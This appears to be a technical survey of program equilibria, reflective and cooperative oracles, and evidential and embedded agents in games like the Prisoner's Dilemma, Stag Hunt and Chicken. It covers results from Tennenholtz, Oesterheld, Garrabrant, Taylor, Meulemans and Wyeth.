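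| NicerBot, or a program that simply matches | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Unconditional cooperator | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Unconditional defector | ε | 1 − ε | 1 + 3ε |
| Best-response agent | ε | 1 − ε | 1 + 3ε |

NicerBot loses only ε against an unconditional defector, but it loses 1 against an unconditional cooperator, because it could have gotten 4 by defecting.

The selection depends on the direction of the small bias. If both programs defect with probability ε and otherwise match, the only fixed point is mutual defection. If one program has a bias of ε towards cooperating and the other an equal bias towards defecting, they cooperate with probabilities 1/(2 − ε) and (1 − ε)/(2 − ε), which are both close to 1/2. For small biases, only their ratio matters. With a 1% bias towards cooperation and a 3% bias towards defection, both programs cooperate about a quarter of the time.

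### Submitting programs instead of moves

Game theorists study such programs in *program games*, in which each player submits a program that reads the other programs and then chooses a move. A Nash equilibrium in the choice of programs is a *program equilibrium*, a term from a 2004 paper by Moshe Tennenholtz. Tennenholtz's program for the Prisoner's Dilemma cooperates if the opponent's code is identical to its own and defects otherwise. If both players submit it, both get 3. A player who submits any other program against it gets at most 1, because it defects. Preston McAfee and J. V. Howard had published the same idea in the 1980s (Oesterheld, 2022, *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria*).

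Tennenholtz also proved a folk theorem for games played once, similar to the one for repeated games. As formulated in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024), a program equilibrium can produce any payoffs that players can reach with independent strategies, provided that each player gets at least its security level. For example, one player could always cooperate while the other cooperates 60% of the time, for payoffs of 1.8 and 3.4. This can be an equilibrium because each program defects if the other departs from the plan.

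These programs are fragile because one extra space in the code turns cooperation into defection. *Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) proposes a program that depends on the opponent's behaviour instead. Like NicerBot, but without an oracle, it cooperates with probability ε and otherwise simulates the opponent's program playing against it and copies the opponent's move. If two copies play, each may simulate the other, which may simulate the first in turn, but eventually one of the simulated programs cooperates without simulating its opponent, and every program above it in the chain copies that move. A version of this program had appeared in a forum comment in 2013.

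To see when this is an equilibrium, suppose the opponent is NicerBot or Oesterheld's program, and a player submits a program that cooperates with probability y. The player expects

1 − y + 3(ε + (1 − ε)y) = 1 + 3ε + (2 − 3ε)y.

This increases with y as long as ε is below 2/3, so the player does best by cooperating with certainty. At ε = 2/3 the player is indifferent, which matches Oesterheld's limit. The limit also fits Oesterheld's comparison of the program to tit for tat. Each level of simulation continues with probability 1 − ε, which corresponds to the discount factor δ in a repeated game, and 1 − ε must be at least 1/3, just as δ had to be for grim trigger.

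Without an oracle, a small ε makes the program slow. The average number of nested simulations is (1 − ε)/ε, or 99 if ε is 1%, whereas NicerBot needs at most two queries on average for any ε. The forum post *A failed solution to open-source game theory* describes a program that copies its opponent's simulated move but defects if the simulation takes more than a second. Slow programs can therefore fail to get cooperation even from opponents that would otherwise cooperate.

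### What simulation can sustain

When a program simulates two opponents, each simulation starts 2(1 − ε) new ones on average, so for ε below 1/2 the simulations can multiply forever. Cooper and colleagues show that the probability that the program ever finishes is then at most ε/(1 − ε), or 1/9 if ε is 10%. A reflective oracle avoids this because a query takes one step no matter how many queries the other program makes.

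Cooper and colleagues solve the problem without an oracle by having each program first draw the number of an imaginary round, with later rounds less likely. If it draws the first round, the program acts immediately. If it draws a later round, it simulates every player in all the earlier rounds, adjusting the random numbers it passes to them so that each acts as if it had drawn the intended round. It then applies a strategy for the repeated game to the resulting history. If all the programs can read the same random numbers, they can sustain any payoffs that are feasible with correlated moves and above each player's security level.

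Without shared random numbers, these programs can sustain fewer outcomes. In one of the paper's examples, three pirates have 30 gold pieces and get 10 each if all cooperate. A lone defector gets 14 and leaves the others with nothing, but if two pirates each hire a lawyer, all three get 9. Suppose the first pirate defects with probability 3/4. The other two pirates' programs each detect this independently with probability at most 3/4, so both hire a lawyer at most 9/16 of the time. The first pirate then averages 10.75, or about 10.66 if the others punish by defecting instead. Both averages are above 10, so cooperation is not an equilibrium of these programs. Cooper and colleagues prove that, without shared randomness, no programs that learn about each other only by simulation can sustain cooperation in this game, although programs that check for identical code can.

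This difficulty does not arise in the Prisoner's Dilemma with the payoffs used here, because each player's payoff, 1 − x + 3y, is the sum of a term that depends only on its own move and a term that depends only on the other player's. For games of this kind, Cooper and colleagues prove that their programs can sustain every feasible pair of payoffs above the security levels, even without shared randomness, so the players again have many equilibria to choose from. In a 2023 interview with Daniel Filan, Oesterheld likewise said that, for AI systems generally, more ways of reaching good equilibria often mean more equilibria.

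### Proofs and Löb's theorem

A program can also try to prove what its opponent will do. FairBot, which Barasz and colleagues published in 2014, searches for a proof in ordinary arithmetic that its opponent cooperates with it. It cooperates if it finds one, and defects otherwise. When two FairBots meet, both cooperate, whereas for matching programs mutual cooperation and mutual defection are equally consistent. The FairBots cooperate because of a result in logic called Löb's theorem. By this theorem, if a system that includes arithmetic proves "if P is provable, then P is true", it also proves P.

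Let P be the statement that both FairBots cooperate.

1. If P is provable, each FairBot finds a proof that the other cooperates, and so cooperates itself. Therefore, if P is provable, P is true.
2. Arithmetic can prove step 1, because it follows directly from the two programs' code.
3. By Löb's theorem, arithmetic proves P. Both searches succeed, and both programs cooperate.

In Filan's interview *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium* (2026), Oesterheld explains that the theorem holds whatever the actions are called, so it does not favour cooperation. Two programs that output A if they can prove that the other outputs A, and B otherwise, will both output A. If A is defection, both defect. The programmer selects the outcome by choosing which statement the program tries to prove, much as the direction of NicerBot's bias selects its fixed point.

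No computer can run an unlimited search for proofs, but Critch (2016) proved a version of Löb's theorem for programs with limited resources and showed that such programs can still cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Programs that search for proofs also cooperate with some programs of other designs. For example, Oesterheld proved that FairBot and the simulation program cooperate with each other. FairBot can prove that if it cooperates, the simulation program will too. By Löb's theorem, it can then prove that the simulation program cooperates, so FairBot cooperates as well.

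PrudentBot, also from Barasz and colleagues, defects against unconditional cooperators because it also requires a proof that its opponent would defect against an unconditional defector. The simulation program cooperates with everyone with probability at least ε, so Oesterheld relaxes the requirement to defecting with probability at least θ. The two programs then cooperate if θ is no more than 1 − ε.

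Reflective oracles have no counterpart to Löb's theorem, since their definition treats all the fixed points of two matching programs alike. In *Prediction Based Robust Cooperation* (2017), Garrabrant tries to recover the theorem's effect with a different kind of prediction. Each player receives a random sample of the other's move, along with what the other player's own prediction showed, and so on. A prediction can also be empty, and a program must specify what it would do in that case even though it has probability zero in actual play. The players' strategies are the long-run frequencies of their moves when one player starts with an empty prediction and each move is then shown to the other player as a prediction. A program that cooperates on an empty prediction and otherwise copies the predicted move always cooperates with itself. Its response to the empty prediction replaces NicerBot's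 ε. A version of PrudentBot also works in this framework, and defects against unconditional cooperators.

### Reasons to adopt a matching program

A best-response agent defects against NicerBot instead of matching it, and earns 1 + 3ε, when submitting a NicerBot would have earned 3. But a programmer can have a causal reason to submit NicerBot. The opponent's program reads the submitted code, so the programmer's choice affects the opponent's move. Kosoy's *superrationality in arbitrary games* proposes an equilibrium that generalises Hofstadter's superrationality. It can be interpreted in a similar way, as the outcome among transparent CDT agents that can modify themselves to a limited extent.

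A programmer's reason to submit NicerBot depends on what the other programmer submits. Against an unconditional defector, NicerBot gets 1 − ε, while another unconditional defector would get 1. Two unconditional defectors are therefore also in program equilibrium, and so are two copies of Tennenholtz's program. NicerBot ensures cooperation if both players submit it, but they still have to select an equilibrium when they choose their programs.

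Garrabrant objects that NicerBot is not a best response to itself, which is true of the version Garrabrant describes. That version cooperates with its opponent's probability of cooperating plus ε. With ε = 0.1, a player who cooperates with probability 0.9 against it still receives full cooperation and gets an expected payoff of 3.1. Against Taylor's version, the same deviation lowers the opponent's probability of cooperating to 0.91, and the player gets only 2.83. Taylor's version is a best response to itself as a program, though defecting would still be better if the opponent's move were held fixed.

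Garrabrant has two further objections, which also apply to Taylor's version. First, there is no obvious way to generalise NicerBot into programs like PrudentBot, which defect against unconditional cooperators. Second, NicerBot does not look like the product of a general decision theory. Its code does not include payoffs, so a programmer who knows the game must decide whether matching is useful and which action to favour. The same program works in Stag Hunt if it favours stag. But in a game where two players each get 1 if they choose different actions and nothing otherwise, two NicerBots would always choose the same action and get nothing.

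Oesterheld generalises the approach by turning strategies for repeated two-player games into programs for a single round, but someone still has to choose a suitable strategy for each game. Armstrong's programs come closer to a general rule because they use the payoffs to search for improvements, but they can miss joint stag, and the oracle determines how the gains are divided. Garrabrant's list of open problems includes building a decision theory for the prediction framework and connecting the framework to reflective oracles.

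## Agents that treat their own action as evidence

Best-response agents defect even against their own copies, because each holds the copy's move fixed while it compares its actions. Evidential decision theory (EDT) instead ranks actions by expected utility conditional on taking them. If an EDT agent expects its copy to match whichever move it makes, it ranks cooperating above defecting. But a single reflective oracle gives the agent no reason to expect this, and it also allows absurd beliefs about actions the agent never takes.

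### Two obstacles for EDT

The first obstacle is that separate calls to a reflective oracle are independent. An EDT agent that knows its opponent's program therefore gets no further evidence about the opponent's move from its own, even if the opponent is an exact copy, so it defects like a causal agent.

The second obstacle is that a probability conditional on an event of probability zero is undefined. The standard illustration is the *5 and 10 problem*, in which an agent can take either a $5 bill or a $10 bill. If it is certain to take the $5, nothing constrains its beliefs about what would happen if it took the $10. It may believe that it would get nothing, so it takes the $5, as it was certain it would.

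An ordinary reflective oracle permits this outcome. Let $10 have utility 1 and $5 have utility 1/2, and suppose the agent takes the $10 with probability x. To compare the two actions evidentially, it can use a machine that runs the whole world twice, including the agent's own program. If the agent takes the $10 in the first run and the $5 in the second, the machine outputs 1 with probability 3/4, following the same formula as the causal comparison machine. Otherwise it flips a fair coin. Overall it outputs 1 with probability

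1/2 + x(1 − x)/4.

If x is strictly between 0 and 1, this is above 1/2, so the oracle's answer must make the agent take the $10. But if x is 0 or 1, the two runs never differ, and the query at 1/2 is a boundary query. Always taking the $5 and always taking the $10 are therefore both consistent.

Having the agent take any action whose probability is exactly zero would not fix this, because no oracle can support that rule. It would let a program take an action if and only if its probability of doing so is zero, which is a contradiction. The agent could instead explore by choosing at random a small fraction of the time. It would then have correct beliefs about both bills, but it would sometimes take the wrong one by design.

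### Correlated oracles and a first attempt

One can correlate the players' moves by drawing a whole oracle at random at the start and having every program use it. The drawn oracle has a fixed answer to every query, so two programs that make the same query get the same answer. Jessica Taylor and five others considered such *oracle distributions* at a workshop at Stanford in May 2015.

Correlation alone does not make best-response agents cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma, because their comparison machines do not account for it. Correlation can even hurt a player. In Matching Pennies, half the oracles could make both players show heads and the other half could make both show tails, so the player who wants a match wins every game. This distribution is still consistent, because each player's opponent shows heads half the time and both players therefore make boundary queries.

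The workshop also tried to define an evidential counterpart of Nash equilibrium. The definition starts with probability distributions over joint outcomes in which each player almost always takes the action with the highest conditional expected utility. An *evidential equilibrium* is a limit of such distributions as the probability of other actions goes to zero. Mutual cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma is an example. If both players cooperate with probability 1 − ε and both defect otherwise, each expects 3 conditional on cooperating and 1 conditional on defecting, however small ε is. Every Nash equilibrium is also an evidential equilibrium, because the players' moves are independent and conditioning on one player's action doesn't change the probabilities of the others' actions.

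However, this definition allows far too many equilibria, because it doesn't restrict which rare outcomes accompany the usual one. Suppose two players each get 1 if they make the same choice and nothing otherwise. With probability 1 − ε, the first chooses heads and the second chooses tails, and with probability ε they do the reverse. Both players always get nothing, so neither action looks better than the other, and their failure to coordinate counts as an equilibrium. After a reader pointed out how little the definition required, Taylor agreed that it was probably wrong. She proposed requiring every joint outcome to have positive probability, but then concluded that this also seemed wrong.

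### Conditional oracles

Taylor later built an EDT agent with a different device, a *conditional oracle*. For machines m₁, n₁, m₂ and n₂, it answers whether the probability that m₁ outputs 1 given that n₁ does is higher than the probability that m₂ outputs 1 given that n₂ does. The construction covers a finite set of machines that always halt with a 0 or a 1 and query the oracle only about each other. There are therefore finitely many possible oracles, and all the machines use a single oracle drawn from a distribution Q.

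Let U be the world program, which contains the agent and outputs 1 if the agent wins. U can represent intermediate utilities by outputting 1 with the corresponding probability. The agent compares the probability that U outputs 1 given action 1 with the probability given action 0, and takes the action with the higher probability.

To avoid dividing by zero, the correctness condition multiplies both sides out. The oracle must answer 1 if

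P(m₁ = 1 and n₁ = 1) × P(n₂ = 1) > P(m₂ = 1 and n₂ = 1) × P(n₁ = 1),

and 0 if the inequality is reversed. If n₁ or n₂ never outputs 1, both sides are zero and any answer is allowed, which would bring the 5 and 10 problem back. Taylor therefore adds a requirement about nearby distributions.

1. Take a sequence of distributions that converges to Q, each of which gives every possible oracle a positive probability. Every agent then takes each of its actions with positive probability, so all the comparisons between actions are well defined.
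2. For each distribution in the sequence, choose a corrected distribution, whose answers are correct about the original.
3. Q is reflective if, for some such sequence, the corrected distributions also converge to Q.

The full definition also accepts Q if it is an average of several such limits. This makes the set of permitted corrections convex, so Kakutani's theorem guarantees that a reflective distribution exists.

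In the 5 and 10 problem, a sequence of distributions in which the agent takes the $10 with probability 1/10, then 1/100, then 1/1,000, and so on converges to one in which it always takes the $5. But in each distribution in the sequence, the agent does better conditional on taking the $10, so the corrected answer is always to take it, and the corrections converge to always taking the $10. Choosing a different sequence doesn't change this. Always taking the $5 is therefore not reflective, and the agent takes the $10 with certainty. It never has to explore, because the small probabilities appear only in the definition.

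The method resembles *trembling-hand perfection* in game theory, which keeps only the Nash equilibria that survive when players have a small chance of making mistakes. But Taylor's definition allows different agents' mistakes to be correlated in any way, which causes problems when an agent has more than two options.

To choose among three actions, Taylor splits the agent into two parts. The first part takes the first action or passes control to the second part, which chooses between the other two. Suppose the actions are worth 0, 1/2 and 1. In a nearby distribution, let δ be the probability that the first part takes 0 and the second part chooses 1, and let δ² be the probability that the first part passes and the second part chooses 1. Conditional on the second part choosing 1, the expected utility is δ/(1 + δ), or about 0.01 if δ is 1%. The second part therefore does better by choosing 1/2,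 and the first part does better by passing. This remains true as δ shrinks, so in one reflective distribution the agent gets 1/2 even though 1 is available.

In effect, the first part threatens to ruin the outcome if the second part chooses well, and the threat works even though its probability is zero in the limit. Taylor suggested solving the problem for a single agent by allowing queries with more than two answers. However, Taylor considered such threats a serious problem for sequential decisions and for teams whose members all want the same outcome.

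### Games between evidential agents

In a game, a conditional oracle distribution produces a joint distribution over outcomes. If every outcome has positive probability, the distribution is an equilibrium exactly when each player gets the same expected utility conditional on each of its actions. Otherwise, some player would strictly prefer one action, the oracle would have to recommend it every time, and the other action would have probability zero. Equilibria in which some outcome has probability zero are harder to characterise because they depend on how nearby distributions approach them.

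In the Prisoner's Dilemma, an evidential player expects a payoff of 3 × P(the other cooperates | it cooperates) from cooperating and 1 + 3 × P(the other cooperates | it defects) from defecting. It therefore cooperates if the first probability exceeds the second by more than 1/3, and is indifferent if the gap is exactly 1/3. Suppose each player cooperates half the time, and they both cooperate with probability 1/3, both defect with probability 1/3, and differ otherwise. Each faces a cooperator with probability 2/3 if it cooperates and 1/3 if it defects. Both actions have an expected payoff of 2, so this is an equilibrium.

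The same calculation works for every probability p of cooperating. If each player cooperates with probability p, and the probability that both cooperate is p² + p(1 − p)/3, each is indifferent between cooperating and defecting and expects 1 + 2p. These equilibria range from mutual defection to mutual cooperation, including both end points. Two matching programs have the same range of payoffs. A second line of equilibria has unequal payoffs, and along it one player can average nearly 3 while the other averages little more than 1.

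In one version of Chicken, swerving has a payoff of 4 whatever the other driver does, while going straight has a payoff of 5 if the other swerves and 0 if they crash. A driver is indifferent if, when it goes straight, the other also goes straight with probability 1/5. If each goes straight with probability q, they therefore crash with probability q/5. Any q up to 5/9 is possible, so there is a line of equilibria, and both drivers have an expected payoff of 4 at every point on it. The outcomes in which one swerves and the other goes straight are also equilibria, but separate from the line.

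Both drivers would do better if each independently went straight 10% of the time, for an expected payoff of 4.05. This is not an equilibrium, because going straight would then be worth 4.5 and each driver would prefer to do it every time.

Stag Hunt has a similar structure, because a hunter who hunts hare always gets 3. It has a line of equilibria in which both hunters expect 3, and a separate equilibrium in which both hunt stag and get 4.

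| Game | Best-response agents with one reflective oracle | EDT agents with different programs | EDT agents with identical programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 1 each | Any equal payoffs from 1 to 3, and some unequal ones | 3 each |
| Stag Hunt | 3 each or 4 each | 3 each or 4 each | 4 each |
| Chicken (version above) | 4 each, or 4 and 5 | 4 each, or 4 and 5 | 4 each |

The last column follows because identical programs make the same query to the same drawn oracle, and so always act alike. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each gets 3 conditional on cooperating and 1 conditional on defecting in every nearby distribution, so cooperation is the only possible answer, just as taking the $10 is. When players are rewarded only for choosing different actions, identical EDT agents get nothing, like two NicerBots, whereas two identical best-response agents with an ordinary reflective oracle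 would succeed half the time.

Adding an irrelevant instruction to one program restores the other equilibria, because the two programs then make different queries and the distribution of oracles determines how closely the answers are correlated. Evidential agents can therefore cooperate where causal agents cannot, but a game that has a single equilibrium for causal agents has infinitely many for evidential ones.

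### Agents that are uncertain about themselves

A player's action can also be evidence about another player's action if the first player is uncertain which program they are both running. Meulemans and colleagues develop this idea for "embedded Bayesian agents". An ordinary Bayesian agent has beliefs about its environment and updates them on what it observes. An embedded agent has beliefs about whole universes, each of which generates the agent's actions as well as its observations, and it updates on both. If it cooperates, it gives more weight to universes in which agents like itself cooperate.

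In each of these universes, the players still choose independently given what has happened so far. Their moves are connected only in the agent's beliefs. If an embedded agent's policy and environment are independent under its prior, it behaves exactly like an ordinary agent, and the usual convergence to approximate Nash equilibria applies.

The agent must give every finite history a positive probability so that its conditional probabilities are defined. Meulemans and colleagues call this condition a "grain of uncertainty". A prior that includes a universe of purely random events satisfies it.

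The main example is a Prisoner's Dilemma played repeatedly by agents that care only about the current round, so threats about the future have no effect and each round is strategically a one-shot game. Each agent initially assigns probability α to the other running the same deterministic policy as itself, and probability 1 − α to the other's policy being a separate draw from the same prior over policies.

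Suppose both players have defected in each of the first k rounds, and let m be the prior probability that a randomly drawn policy would have done so. This history requires one draw of such a policy if the players are copies and two if they are separate, so the odds that they are copies are α to (1 − α)m. These odds rise as m falls, and they do not depend on which action the agent is now considering.

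Let β be the resulting probability that the other player is a copy. A copy cooperates if the agent does, but a separate player's action doesn't depend on the agent's. With the payoffs used here, cooperating is better than defecting by 2β − (1 − β), which is positive if β is above 1/3. With the payoffs that Meulemans and colleagues use, where mutual cooperation gives each player 2 and a lone defector gets 3, β must be above 1/2 for cooperating to be better.

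In a game played only once, β equals α, so these agents cooperate if they start out more than one-third sure that they are copies. In the repeated game, they can start out less sure and still end up cooperating. If α is 10%, they cooperate once m is below about 0.22. Suppose that 10% of the prior over policies is on policies that never stop defecting against a defector, and that half of the remaining policies that are still defecting stop after each round. Then m is 0.55 after one round, 0.325 after two and about 0.21 after three, so the agents defect for three rounds and cooperate from then on. If 30% of the prior is on policies that never stop, m never falls far enough, and the agents defect forever.

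Meulemans and colleagues defend a large α on grounds of simplicity, since describing two identical agents takes about half as much information as describing two different ones of similar complexity. They also prove that under a Solomonoff prior, which favours universes with short programs, the agent's policy and its environment are never independent, whatever the choice of programming language and oracle. But the theorem does not guarantee that the dependence is strong enough for cooperation in a particular game, and the choice of language can matter a great deal before the agent has much evidence.

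An agent without evidential reasoning can behave in the same way. In another example, an ordinary Bayesian agent assigns probability α to an environment that copies its move. It ends up cooperating under the same condition on α because it believes its cooperation causes the other player's. This belief is false, since both players choose at the same time, but the agent never sees anything that contradicts it.

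### Equilibria with coupled beliefs

Once an embedded agent has learned to predict itself, the 5 and 10 problem returns in a milder form. An agent that always cooperates becomes nearly certain that it will keep cooperating, so its beliefs about what would happen if it defected depend on hypotheses it has almost ruled out. Meulemans and colleagues define two kinds of equilibrium that differ in how these beliefs are treated.

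In a *subjective embedded equilibrium*, each player's policy is the best evidential response to its beliefs, and those beliefs match what happens. For actions with probability zero, the definition takes limits of beliefs that give every history a positive probability, much as Taylor's does. Meulemans and colleagues show that mutual cooperation in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma is such an equilibrium, using the distribution from the 2015 workshop, in which both players cooperate with probability 1 − ε and both defect with probability ε.

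In an *embedded equilibrium*, the players also agree on what would follow from an action that nobody takes. They share a distribution q over the universes that might have existed, and a player considering such an action conditions q on it. This rule distinguishes embedded equilibrium from Aumann's *correlated equilibrium*, in which a shared device sends the players correlated private messages, and a player who ignores its own message still expects the others to follow theirs.

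Which outcomes are embedded equilibria depends heavily on q. Mutual cooperation is an embedded equilibrium if, under q, a defector would face a cooperator with probability at most 2/3. Mutual defection is one if a cooperator would face a cooperator with probability at most 1/3. Neither condition requires the players to be similar. Suppose that under q each player independently cooperates half the time. A player in a cooperative pair then expects 2.5 from defecting and keeps cooperating because that pays 3, while a player in a defecting pair expects 1.5 from cooperating and switches because defecting pays only 1. If each player instead cooperates independently a quarter of the time under q, both outcomes are equilibria.

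This is an odd reason for independent players to cooperate. If a player in the cooperative pair considers defecting, it concludes that it must be in another universe and discards what it knew about its partner. A causal theorist would object that the partner will still cooperate. The choice of q therefore needs its own justification, such as a shared origin or a designer's decision to have an agent play against itself. Meulemans and colleagues prove that if the players start with identical beliefs that meet the conditions for learning, their play approaches an approximate embedded equilibrium. Which equilibrium they approach still depends partly on those initial beliefs.

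The problem is worse when the players must also learn the rewards. Meulemans and colleagues prove that any combination of deterministic policies, in any environment, is then a subjective embedded equilibrium for some set of beliefs. Each player need only believe that doing anything else would be disastrous, a belief it never tests. The same is true of ordinary Bayesian players, so the result is not specific to evidential reasoning.

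### Self-AIXI and the problem of trusting oneself

The agents discussed so far plan their whole future. Self-AIXI, which Catt and colleagues proposed in 2023, instead predicts its later actions and optimises only the next one. It has one set of beliefs about its environment, which it updates on its observations, and another about its own policy, which it updates on its actions.

Wyeth (2025), in *Unbounded Embedded Agency*, combines the two sets of beliefs into one. After a history h, this agent takes the action a that maximises

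E[γ₁r₁ + γ₂r₂ + … | h, a],

where the r's are rewards and the γ's discount later ones. The expectation comes from reflective-oracle Solomonoff induction, the kind of universal prediction that Kusum studies, applied here to the agent's actions as well as its observations. Meulemans and colleagues independently study an agent of the same kind, which they call a one-step planner.

Predicting its own actions is useful to an agent that might not act as it plans. Wyeth describes a robot that cleans up a nuclear disaster site, where radiation in some rooms flips bits in its memory and makes it misbehave. The classical agent AIXI plans its future actions but does not predict them, so it would keep entering these rooms, planning to behave properly. Wyeth's agent can learn that it tends to misbehave there, and stay out.

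The disadvantage is that the agent may distrust itself without reason. In an example called "sink or swim", an agent can jump into the water and swim to a better island. It swims well, but it could also choose to sink after jumping. If it expects that it would choose to sink, it stays where it is and never discovers that it would have swum.

Wyeth's main theorem was meant to show that enough self-trust prevents this. It assumes a deterministic environment and an agent that assigns probability at least 1 − δ to the hypothesis that it is itself, acting in its actual environment. Wyeth claimed that for any ε, the agent's expected reward is within ε of the best possible if δ is small enough. Wyeth later added a note that the theorem is currently broken, because the agent may underestimate the value of actions it does not take. He suggests that a cooperative oracle might repair the theorem, but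 doubts that it is true as stated.

Sink or swim shows how the assumption can hold without the conclusion. Let staying be worth 1/2, swimming across 1 and sinking 0. Suppose the agent is 99% sure that it is the agent just described, which stays, and puts most of the remaining 1% on hypotheses in which it jumps and sinks. The main hypothesis gives jumping a probability of zero, so only the other 1% counts when the agent conditions on jumping. The agent therefore expects jumping to be worth almost nothing and stays, as the main hypothesis predicts, and it would still stay if it were 99.9% sure.

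Self-AIXI has the same difficulty. Catt and colleagues proved that it converges to optimal planning if its predictions about actions it does not take meet a certain condition, and conjectured that all reasonable classes of hypotheses satisfy this condition. Wyeth objects that the condition practically assumes the conclusion. Meulemans and colleagues disproved the conjecture by constructing a computable environment and a Solomonoff prior with which such an agent never converges, even though its beliefs include the truth. The failure persists if the agent plans any fixed number of steps ahead, but not if it plans ever further ahead with increasingly accurate calculations.

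### What remains for the oracle to decide

Neither work establishes which equilibrium the agents reach. Wyeth expects that treating its own actions as evidence would affect how an agent plays against copies of itself, and suggests using a specially chosen cooperative oracle for such games, but does not study this case. In the examples of Meulemans and colleagues, whether the agents permanently cooperate or permanently defect depends on the prior.

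Wyeth also shows that the agent's joint beliefs and Self-AIXI's two separate sets of beliefs assign every history the same probability to within a constant factor. Either agent can therefore learn what the other assumes, given enough experience. This helps little in a one-shot game, where a constant factor in the prior can decide whether the agent cooperates.

Even with a fixed prior, the agent's expectations may depend on how the oracle completes programs that never halt. These completions can matter most after actions the agent considers very unlikely, because few other hypotheses may then have much weight.

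Meulemans and colleagues propose an alternative without this freedom, the *reflective universal inductor*. It mixes the predictions of programs that can query an oracle about whether the mixture itself gives the next bit a probability above p. Programs that never produce another bit add nothing to the forecast, so the forecast needs no completion. However, all agents that use the inductor must have the same prior, and a program must limit in advance how many queries it makes before each bit of output. The agents can therefore only approximate planning over an unlimited future.

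The oracle may still answer at random when the probability is exactly p, and the existence proof again relies on a fixed point. Meulemans and colleagues leave open whether each prior has one reflective universal inductor or several.

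## Choosing the oracle by Pareto efficiency

Garrabrant, Sam Eisenstat, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nisan Stiennon first tried to improve on NicerBot with a program that would cooperate with its copy under every reflective oracle and never lose even ε to an opponent. In 2017 they proposed choosing a better oracle instead. A *cooperative oracle* is a reflective oracle that, roughly, leads the players in each game to a Pareto-efficient member of their equilibrium set. It must still answer every query correctly, and each program still follows its own code. Garrabrant explains that efficiency serves only to choose between fixed points. Appel, who posts as Diffractor, developed the idea further in 2018.

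### Efficient members of an equilibrium set

Each player's program determines which strategies are permitted responses to a given combination of strategies. For a best-response agent, these are its best replies. For a matching program, the only permitted response is to cooperate with the same probability as its opponent. A combination belongs to the equilibrium set if each player's strategy is a permitted response to that combination. If every player's permitted responses meet the conditions of Kakutani's theorem, the equilibrium set is non-empty and compact.

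*Cooperative Oracles: Nonexploited Bargaining* (2017), the second post in Garrabrant's series, shows that the set then has an efficient member. The proof keeps only the members that give the first player its highest payoff, then the ones among these that are best for the second player, and so on. Because the set is compact and payoffs vary continuously with strategies, some member survives each step. A survivor is efficient because any member that improved on it for one player without harming another would have survived in its place. This method favours earlier players, but it is used only to prove existence. If there are several efficient members, Garrabrant's procedure picks one arbitrarily.

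### The jailer

This works for a single game with a fixed list of players. But an oracle answers queries about every program, and Garrabrant treats each program as a player whose utility function could be written as a comment in its code. For every such player there is another with the opposite utility function, so any change that helps one harms the other. Every reflective oracle is therefore Pareto-efficient, and the criterion excludes none of them.

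Adding one player can prevent Pareto efficiency from ruling out any outcome. Suppose two prisoners use matching programs in the Prisoner's Dilemma. If each cooperates with probability x, each gets 1 + 2x, as before. A jailer who wants long sentences has no moves and receives minus the sum of the prisoners' payoffs, or −2 − 4x. Raising x helps the prisoners but hurts the jailer, and lowering it does the reverse. Every x from 0 to 1 is therefore efficient for the three of them, including x = 0, where both prisoners defect.

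### Counting only the players who matter to a game

The prisoners' programs never consult the oracle about the jailer, but the jailer's payoff depends on what the prisoners do. *Cooperative Oracles: Stratified Pareto Optima and Almost Stratified Pareto Optima* (2017), Garrabrant's third post, uses this asymmetry to decide whose interests count.

A player *depends on* another if its program or its utility function may query the oracle about that other player. Dependence passes along chains, so a player also depends on whatever those players depend on, and every player depends on itself. One outcome is a *stratified Pareto improvement* on another for a player P if it meets three conditions:

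- P gets a higher payoff;
- no player that P depends on gets a lower payoff;
- every player that does not depend on P keeps the same strategy.

An outcome in the equilibrium set is stratified Pareto optimal for P if no other outcome in the set is such an improvement over it for P. In a self-contained game, whose players depend only on each other, this is ordinary Pareto efficiency among the players.

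Raising x is now an improvement for each prisoner, because both prisoners gain and neither depends on the jailer, who loses. The jailer can never have a stratified improvement. That would require changing the prisoners' strategies, which must stay the same because the prisoners do not depend on the jailer. So x = 1 is the only outcome that is optimal for all three players.

In Appel's version, the notation for the direction of dependence appears inconsistent. The intended reading must be that a player's improvement may not harm the players it depends on, because the reverse gives the wrong result in the jailer example. Under the reverse reading, a prisoner's improvement would not be allowed to harm the jailer, so raising x would be ruled out. The jailer's improvement would be allowed to harm the prisoners and change their strategies, so lowering x would be permitted. The only optimal outcome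 would then be x = 0, which gives the prisoners the longest possible sentences.

A commenter objected that the definition is stricter than ordinary Pareto improvement because it requires some players to stay unchanged. Under a stricter definition, fewer changes would count as improvements, so more outcomes would be optimal, when the aim was to have fewer. Appel replied that the definition is weaker, but neither kind of improvement includes the other. Raising x in the jailer's presence is a stratified improvement but not an ordinary one. Moving two unrelated pairs of hunters from hare to stag at once is an ordinary improvement but not a stratified one, because for a hunter in either pair, the other pair must stay the same. This does no harm here, because the pairs can move one at a time, and each move is a stratified improvement.

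The commenter suggested dropping the condition about unrelated players, but without it there may be no optimal outcome. Suppose two best-response agents each get 1 if they choose the same side of a coin and 0 otherwise, while one spectator hopes for heads and a second hopes for tails. Without the condition, if both players choose tails, switching them to heads is an improvement for the first spectator, because the players are no worse off and the first spectator does not depend on the second. If both choose heads, switching them to tails is an improvement for the second spectator for the same reason. Randomising is worse for the players than either outcome. With the condition, neither switch counts as an improvement, because the players do not depend on the spectators, so both heads and tails are optimal.

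For finitely many players, an optimal outcome always exists. One starts with a group whose members depend on nobody outside it, chooses an efficient outcome for that group, and fixes its strategies. One then repeats the step with the remaining players. Later choices cannot make earlier ones inefficient, because the earlier players do not depend on the later ones.

### How small a dependence counts

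The definition doesn't consider how strongly one player's payoff depends on another player. A commenter on Garrabrant's post imagined that the third player, the jailer, must choose one of the prisoners to receive a bonus of 10⁻¹⁰. The prisoners' payoffs now depend on the jailer. If the jailer still receives minus the sum of their payoffs, raising x harms a player they depend on, so it is no longer a stratified improvement. Every x is optimal again, although it would be natural for the prisoners to ignore such a small bonus.

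The jailer also becomes a participant if a matching program queries the oracle about the jailer and then discards the answer, because the definition is based on which queries a program may make, not on their effect. Mutual defection then becomes optimal. The jailer cannot cause this alone, since only the prisoners' code and utility functions determine whom the prisoners depend on.

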